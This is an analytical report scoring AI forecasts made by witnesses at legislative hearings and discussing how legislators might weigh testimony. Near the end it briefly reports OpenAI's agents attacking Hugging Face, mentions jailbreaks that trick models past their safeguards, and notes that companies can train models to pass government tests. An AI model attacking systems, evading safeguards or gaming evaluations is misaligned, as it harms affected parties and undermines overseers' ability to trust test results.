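Fifteen forecasts were wrong or only partly right. Only company witnesses expected too much too soon, in eight forecasts that include General Motors' cars joining Lyft and Jack Clark's "country of geniuses in a data center". Three witnesses expected too little: Urmson on state rules, Maike Osborne on AI's powers of persuasion, and Jeffrey Westling on whether society could cope with deepfakes without new laws. The other four forecasts went wrong in other ways. For example, Sam Altman expected OpenAI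 to have the largest AI site, but xAI did.

When company witnesses were wrong, they tended to predict developments too early. The sample has too few errors by academics and advocates to say whether either group tended to be too early or too late.

### Moving the ambiguous witnesses

Fei-Fei Li, Eric Schmidt, Oren Etzioni and Gary Marcus could each plausibly fit in a different group. Marcus, for example, counts as an academic but had signed the letter calling for a pause in AI training, as an advocate might.

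| How to sort them | Company | Academic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the witness list | 15 of 27 (56%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| By background, with Schmidt as company and Li and Etzioni as academics | 14 of 26 (54%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| As kindly to companies as possible, with Li and Schmidt as company and Marcus as advocate | 17 of 29 (59%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

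Company witnesses have the lowest success rate in every row, but advocates are first, second or some way behind academics depending on which group three or four people are placed in. In the last row, academics lead company witnesses by 23 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The academics' successes also came mostly from four people. Marcus, Citron, Mary Cummings and Jaime Carbonell made ten of the 13 successful forecasts, and Marcus made four of those.

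### What 47 results can support

In the original sorting, academics lead company witnesses by 31 points. If the forecasts were independent, a rough 95% range for the true gap would be 6 to 57 points. Regrading one of the academics' successful forecasts as "partly borne out" would make the range include zero.

Telling apart two groups of more similar skill would take far more forecasts. Suppose one group is right 60% of the time ($p_1$) and another 70% ($p_2$), with an average of 65% ($\bar p$). Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. In the formula for the number of forecasts needed from each group, those two choices become the constants 1.96 and 0.84:

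$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx\frac{(1.96\times0.675+0.84\times0.671)^2}{0.01}\approx 356$$

The sample has 15 results from academics over ten years, and at that rate it would take more than two centuries to reach 356. A more thorough search of the hearings would find more, but even studies designed to collect forecasts have trouble getting 356. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

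The figure of 356 refers to independent forecasts. Forecasts made in the same year about the same technology aren't independent, because one event can decide many of them at once. If self-driving software proves harder to write than everyone expected, GM, Audi and the trade association will all miss their dates. If language models keep improving as they grow, everyone who expected capable AI soon will look right for the same reason. Ten such forecasts therefore provide closer to one forecast's worth of evidence than ten.

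Statisticians allow for this with a correction. If forecasts come in clusters of $m$, and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of forecasts needed rises by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.2 within clusters of ten forecasts, a researcher would need 2.8 times as many forecasts from each group, or about 1,000 instead of 356. The true correlation for testimony is unknown, but 0.2 doesn't seem high for witnesses discussing the same AI systems at the same hearing. Several forecasts in the sample also come from the same person, which further increases the number needed.

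The sample can't show which group forecasts best, but the company witnesses in it gave more dates and, when they were wrong, tended to predict events too early.

### Older evidence on experts

Doubts about expert forecasters predate these hearings. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades.

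Philip Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that experts' forecasts were barely better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. A doctorate or access to classified information made almost no difference. Well-known experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

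If AI witnesses resemble Tetlock's experts, their job titles should be poor predictors of their accuracy. The comparison isn't perfect, because a lab leader can influence the outcome by deciding to build the system in the forecast, a kind of control that a political analyst predicting a government's fall doesn't have.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of groups is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some participants were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, most of whom aren't specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are known so far.

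Overall, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, but on AI the experts were more accurate. Four questions were about how well AI would do on three standard tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

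Both groups' forecasts were far too slow, but the experts' were less so. Like Tetlock's experts, individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that it surveys every month. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it asked how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

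By spring 2026, the experts had mostly lost their lead over the superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected 2030. The knowledge that gave experts their lead in 2022 seems to have spread, at least among people who follow AI closely.

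The "experts" on the monthly panel include industry leaders and policy researchers as well as scientists, so they aren't equivalent to the academic witnesses. The results are better evidence of whether knowing about AI helps people forecast than of whether professors forecast better than chief executives.

### Company leaders outside the hearing room

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts about test results, revenue and other measures. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

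Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

This matches the testimony, where company witnesses also erred by predicting things too early. But Todd covers a short period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone who tended to predict early dates would have done well. He also chose the comparisons himself. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

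According to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, three months after telling a House committee much the same. Marcus, the academic with the most successes in the testimony sample, was therefore wrong about one of the biggest advances of the period. His successes were undated forecasts about misuse and the spread of AI, and he evidently wasn't as good at predicting what AI would soon be able to do.

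### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid one weakness of testimony, because the people who run them choose whom to ask without knowing what they will say. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers, among other things, how long AI would take to become capable of 32 specific tasks. For each task, they gave the number of years at which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this.

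Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers in early 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% for every task. He calculated that a more cautious group, expecting every task to take 1.5 times as long, would have done worse, at 0.27, as would a more excited group expecting every task 1.5 times sooner, at 0.29.

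That is a respectable result for academics and industry scientists who were not trying to influence a committee's opinion of them. Levermore admits the grading was partly subjective and gives a 90% range of seven to 15 tasks completed. He also notes that AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

Researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher thought AI would need 50 years to come up with theorems good enough for the top journals and prove them. Ten years later, AI had at least proved theorems of that standard. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to Todd. AI solved a problem of that kind less than two years later.

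Researchers' longer-range dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Korzekwa and others gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. A survey a year earlier had put the first date at 2060. A committee that invited one of these researchers at random could have heard a date far from these medians.

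Wording is only part of the explanation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers checked. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Among the witnesses, for example, Brockman and Etzioni were both lab leaders, but only one of them thought general AI might be close. If witnesses in the same group disagree this much, knowing a witness's group can't help a legislator very much.

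### Did the subject matter more than the witness?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following year's edition grades them. It has graded 69 since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The equivalent figures for dated forecasts in testimony are 55% and 64%. The difference is well within chance, and it would not be surprising if witnesses before a legislature were about as accurate as people who forecast AI every year. (The reviewers grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict and try to predict unlikely events.)

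The reviewers' success varied widely by subject. Up to the 2024 edition, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment. They attribute most of the misses to timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Spending did reach that level, but after the deadline.

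*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports much the same pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier work. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up, but he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and little of either appeared. Nardo argues that people earned good reputations as forecasters by taking steep graphs seriously, which doesn't help predict politics.

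Witnesses from different groups rarely forecast the same thing. Car companies gave launch dates, law professors described abuses, and lab leaders described what their models would do next. Some of the apparent difference in accuracy between groups therefore comes from the subjects they addressed. A fair test would involve asking every witness the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel.

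### Four explanations for the differences

Suppose the differences are real, and company witnesses do forecast abilities well while tending to be early. At least four explanations are possible.

Inside knowledge is the most obvious explanation for the company witnesses' record. People at the laboratories see results months before anyone else, and none of the nine company forecasts about abilities failed outright. AI experts also beat superforecasters in 2022. But if private information were the main reason, company witnesses should do best when talking about their own companies. They made four forecasts plainly about their own products or sites, and two came true. Of their other 23, 13 came true, about the same rate. With only four cases, this is weak evidence against the inside-knowledge explanation.

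Commercial interest would explain why companies' predicted dates are too early, since a technology that is about to arrive attracts investment and makes new laws seem urgent. But honest enthusiasm produces the same error, because people who think a technology will soon work are more likely to take a job building it. Only cases where optimism and self-interest point in different directions can separate the two explanations. Urmson's forecast is the one clear case among the errors, because it was too pessimistic and supported the national rules that Google wanted, but one case isn't enough to settle the question.

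The 2022 tournament is more useful for judging whether company witnesses were lucky in the decade they testified, because it asked about green technology as well as AI, and green technology progressed more slowly than expected.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | The results occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
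| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The specialists in both AI and green technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists look perceptive but left the green technology specialists less accurate than the superforecasters. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly. The comparison rests on only a few questions, but it shows that experts can seem to have special insight without having any, and that people can be too optimistic even when they aren't promoting a product to legislators.

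The testimony gives this explanation some support too. Company witnesses got about the same share of forecasts right in 2016 to 2019 (nine of 16) as in 2023 to 2025 (six of 11). But outright failures fell from five of 16 to one of 11, and a larger share of the errors were near misses. Witnesses who tended to expect things early did badly with cars and much better with language models. Company witnesses may also have become better forecasters or learned to word their forecasts more safely. The sample doesn't show whether those changes explain the results or whether early forecasts were simply more likely to come true in the later period.

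This comparison also can't show how much the choice of witnesses matters. A chairman who wants an alarming hearing can invite a professor who will provide one. Committees also like famous witnesses, and Tetlock found that famous experts forecast less accurately than obscure ones. So the academics who testified may be quite unlike academics in general, and the same goes for company leaders and advocates.

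Committees chose everyone who spoke at these hearings, so the testimony includes no uninvited people to compare them with. British inquiries also take written evidence from people they never question, so a researcher could compare the written forecasts of invited witnesses with those of people who only submitted evidence in writing. If the invited witnesses were more alarming, more reassuring or less accurate, that difference would be the effect of the committee's choice.

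## How much weight legislators should give a forecast

Legislators have to weigh each forecast separately, because the scorecard gives them little reason to trust company leaders, academics or advocates as a group. It helps to ask first why they are hearing from the witness.

### Who gets a hearing

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up about 25% of the witnesses, businesses and trade associations 17%, and think tanks and universities 8%. Other committee members can suggest witnesses, but the chair decides who testifies.

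The three political scientists also counted how often speakers in House transcripts used words that tend to signal policy analysis rather than anecdote. Officials and researchers used the largest share of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the smallest. The gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The counts also describe how people talk and don't measure whether they are right.

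*How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) finds that committees invite more officials, researchers and corporations when they have no bill to consider. Once they have a bill, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose members will feel its effects. When the president belongs to the other party, officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rises by two. Political convenience therefore affects which experts Congress hears, which the paper concludes can both inform and distort policymaking.

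*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. Leach argues that together these ideas make present harms seem worth accepting and strict rules seem futile or un-American.

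A witness's caveats can be lost when a legislator repeats the forecast. In May 2023 Sam Altman testified that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. Ten weeks later Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The claim about influence is weaker. Leach quotes an NVIDIA executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke in May 2023, before the executive testified, so he can't have got it from the executive. The largest promise Leach quotes, that general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell. Leach doesn't count how often each idea came up, or compare these hearings with any others.

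Leach also says that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight as purely from the technology industry. Five more had current or past ties to it, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to warn about it. Even eight of 21 is 38%, more than twice the usual share for business in Ban and colleagues' data. More strikingly, no federal officials appeared at these six hearings, though they are normally a quarter of all witnesses.

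Industry seems to have less of an advantage when anyone can comment without an invitation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 written comments that companies, universities and others sent to federal agencies about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Citations don't make a comment correct, and the study covered comments to agencies rather than testimony to Congress. Still, it suggests that a committee worried about hearing too much from companies could get plenty of evidence from people it hasn't invited.

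### Would the witness have said it anyway?

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of testimony should change a listener's mind:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{event will happen})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{event will not happen})}$$

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the statement if the forecast is true divided by its probability if the forecast is false.

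Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do most of a programmer's work within three years. The head of a company that sells AI coding tools testifies that it will. Customers and investors like to hear this, so the senator guesses that the witness would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it weren't. Multiplying the senator's initial odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.8, raises the estimate from 20% to about 22%.

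Now suppose the same forecast comes from the head of a firm that hires out programmers, whose business would be ruined if the forecast came true. The senator guesses that this witness would make the forecast 30% of the time if it were true and only 5% if it weren't. The ratio is 6, so the estimate rises to 60%.

Declining to make a forecast can also be informative. If the seller of coding tools declined, the ratio would be 0.1/0.2, and the senator's estimate should drop from 20% to 11%, a much bigger change than the forecast would have caused.

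These percentages are invented, and a senator would have to invent them too, because the scorecard doesn't record what witnesses would have said if the evidence had pointed the other way. But a rough guess about whether the witness would have said the same thing anyway is often enough to tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio of 6.

Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when they reached their forecasts independently. If three independent witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 8, which raises a 20% probability to 67%. If all three got the idea from one report, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to 33%. Andrew Moore and Greg Brockman shared a source in this way in 2016, when both gave senators growth forecasts that came from Accenture.

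A chair's choice of witnesses can weaken the evidence further. If ten of 100 qualified people expect general AI within three years, a chair can produce a unanimously alarmed panel by inviting three of those ten, or a unanimously calm one by inviting three of the others. The committee then learns almost nothing about the technology from a witness's opinion alone, so it should concentrate on the data and reasons the witness brings.

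### When alarm and reassurance both pay

The rule is hardest to apply to the companies that build AI, because it is often unclear which statements go against their interest. Reassuring legislators helps these companies avoid regulation, but raising alarm can also benefit them, because it makes their products sound powerful and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more.

Companies also want different things from regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million supporting candidates who want lighter regulation. Both groups still support some guardrails, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

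A few statements in the sample seem to have gone against the witness's interests. In 2017 Mitch Bainwol, speaking for carmakers that wanted Congress to clear the way for self-driving cars, correctly said that sales of the most automated cars to consumers were unlikely before 2025. Chris Urmson's warning about state rules served Google's interests and turned out to be wrong. These two cases fit the rule that a forecast deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interests, but they are too few to prove it.

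Companies' requests for regulation have changed much faster than their accounts of the danger. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which the company said risked "bogging down innovation". When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman that May how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, Altman said he thought it would be "disastrous".

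Cruz had asked about government approval, not about companies checking their own systems before release, so the summary at the top of an unofficial transcript makes Altman's answer sound more extreme than it was. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. But a licence is a form of prior approval, so he did reverse himself on that point. Microsoft had also proposed licences for highly capable models in 2023, and its president, Brad Smith, warned against "pre-approval requirements" at the same 2025 hearing.

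Google's position changed less, since it had already argued against a single new AI regulator in 2023. In its March 2025 filing, it wanted the government to rely on existing regulations and override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

OpenAI then changed direction again. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief of global affairs, welcomed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Two months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he called for mandatory national safety requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, these would include compulsory pre-release tests of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

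Growing danger could explain the request of 2026 but not the change in 2025, because models had become more capable since 2023. Altman said he had learned more about how the world works and was more afraid of rules going too far. He may well have meant it, but his answers also suited the chairmen asking. Blumenthal wanted regulation in 2023, and Cruz opposed it in 2025. A request that follows the chairman's wishes is almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

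The 2026 request is slightly better evidence because neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both gave OpenAI good reasons to look responsible, and one national law would also be easier to follow than many state laws.

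When a company sells shares to the public, legislators can check its testimony against its prospectus. American law makes the company liable for misleading statements in the prospectus, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a first public sale of shares. A committee could compare the risks listed in the prospectus with the company's testimony and ask about any differences.

### Probability and stakes

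An accurate forecast can be useless to a legislator, and a forecast that will probably fail can be a good reason to act. Let $p$ be the probability of a harm, $L$ the loss it would cause, $C$ the cost of a precaution, and $r$ the share by which the precaution reduces the probability. The precaution is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose one witness gives a 20% chance of an AI-run cyberattack that would shut hospitals across the country, and another gives a 60% chance of a wave of AI-written fake reviews. In each case a precaution would halve the risk. The figures are invented.

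| | Cyberattack | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 20% | 60% |
| Loss if it happens | $50 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected saving | $5 billion | $60 million |
| Probability needed to justify the cost | 4% | 100% |

The legislator should pay for the first precaution and not the second. Even if the first witness exaggerated fourfold and the true chance of an attack was only 5%, the first precaution would still be worth buying. The second would lose money even if the second witness were exactly right. With the first precaution in place, the first witness's figure implies a 90% chance that no attack happens, in which case somebody will say that the legislator wasted $1 billion.

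This also shows that testimony deserves close attention when it could change the decision. A senator who initially puts the chance of the cyberattack at 2% should not act, because acting requires 4%. A witness with a ratio of 1.125 leaves the estimate at about 2%, but a witness with a ratio of 6 raises it to 11%, which is enough to act. If the senator had started at 20%, neither witness would have changed the decision.

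The serious objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, the same precaution would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%, and nobody can tell from testimony whether a risk is 0.02% or 0.002%. In such cases members would do better to ask witnesses about the precaution's cost, its side effects and whether it would halve the risk, which people can study now.

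### Asking better questions

The easiest improvement is to ask every forecaster for a date, a probability and the observation that would show whether the forecast was right. Asking sometimes works. Maike Osborne gave MPs a five-year forecast only after Aaron Bell pressed for one, and Saunders gave senators his figure of at least 10% in about three years when Blumenthal asked. Numerical probabilities also carry information that verbal ones lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) analysed nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate.

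Asking a witness for a probability takes perhaps half a minute of a member's five. The main objection is that witnesses will invent a number or refuse to give one, as the companies' staff did before the New York City Council. A member can make both easier to spot by asking how likely the event is by each of several dates. Someone who has thought about the question will usually give consistent figures.

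Written questions after the hearing give witnesses time to think, and committees already use them. They take some staff time and delay the printed record. In 2018, Barbara Comstock's written questions led the Government Accountability Office to admit that its study hadn't focused on general AI. One drawback is that lawyers and public relations staff may write the replies. That matters less for a date or a probability than for a general statement, and the sample suggests that witnesses are more careful on paper anyway. A good question would quote the witness's boldest spoken claim and ask whether they stand by it.

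### Recalling witnesses and keeping a register

A committee could also invite witnesses back to review their old forecasts. A 1999 review of experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock offers some evidence on the likely effect. They found that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. People who have to defend a position they have already taken tend to hold to it more firmly. So committees should tell witnesses about the review before they testify, and members should ask how witnesses reached their forecasts as well as whether the forecasts came true.

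The main drawback of recalling witnesses is the hearing time it takes. Congress hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, according to Ban and colleagues, so a recalled witness would take a scarce place at a hearing. A written review would take less time. A more serious risk is that a chair would recall only opponents whose forecasts had failed. A fixed rule, such as reviewing every dated forecast when it comes due, would prevent that.

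A public register of witnesses' forecasts could apply such a rule. Legislatures already have something similar for budgets. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The US Congressional Budget Office compares its own record with those of the administration and private forecasters. No legislature appears to keep such a register for its witnesses, so there is no direct evidence that one would work. This sample contains about ten forecasts a year, and at that rate one analyst could maintain the AI entries alongside other work.

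A nonpartisan office should score the forecasts, because people would argue about the verdicts. Even a nonpartisan office might still lose its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until 1995, when the new Republican majority in the House ended its funding. Ban and colleagues found that the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% in the two committees that had relied on the office most. The House cut committee staff at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. Committees seem to need some experts of their own to find good outside experts.

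The strongest objection to a register is that witnesses who expect a score will hedge. Brier scoring, in which lower is better, discourages them from retreating to 50%. A witness who believes that something is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 50%. But it doesn't discourage witnesses from saying only that something "could" happen, so the register should also show how many of each witness's forecasts nobody can check. In this sample, 38 of 101 forecasts already can't be checked, so scoring would do much damage only if it made witnesses a good deal vaguer.

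Some witnesses might refuse to testify. Altman declined an invitation to the September 2026 hearing, and a published list of his past errors would probably not have made him more willing to attend. A committee can subpoena witnesses, but it won't want to do that for every forecast. This is a real drawback, and it would most affect the people whose knowledge committees most need.

### Independent panels

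A panel of forecasters who aren't asking Congress for anything would give members a starting estimate before a witness speaks. Pooling many people's answers helped in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Thirty people working five hours a month at $100 an hour would cost $180,000 a year, plus the cost of staff to write clear questions.

Panels can be badly wrong, though. The tournament's AI experts gave AI only an 8.6% chance of the gold-medal result it went on to achieve at the Mathematical Olympiad. A different panel overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory biology, expecting a much larger benefit than the 2025 trial found.

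Legislators have reason to combine a panel's forecast with a witness's testimony. A senator who started from the panel's 8.6% forecast on the Olympiad and then heard testimony with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have reached 36%, much closer to what happened. Having the panel's forecast also makes it easy for members to ask what the witness knows that the panel doesn't.

### Measuring progress

Brockman urged Congress in 2016 and 2018 to have the government measure progress in AI. The United States now has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tests advanced models, on an operating budget of $15 million. Three estimates of what it should cost are higher, and all come from people who want the centre to grow. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do what the administration has asked of it. Congressman Jay Obernolte puts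 the figure at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

Going from $15 million to $84 million would cost another $69 million a year. The extra money would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, like the cyberattack above, by about 0.14 percentage points.

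A 2026 case gives some evidence of what happens without agreed measurements. The government put export controls on Anthropic after a dispute about jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Officials and companies had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak was, and an unnamed source told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

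But government testers may struggle to keep up. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The testers also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company that knows the test can train its models to pass it.

Brockman's case shows how badly a measured trend can mislead people who extend it into a forecast. It also shows why the measuring has to continue. Growth had stalled by mid-2020, so an official annual figure would have shown the committee, three years before the deadline, that his forecast was failing.
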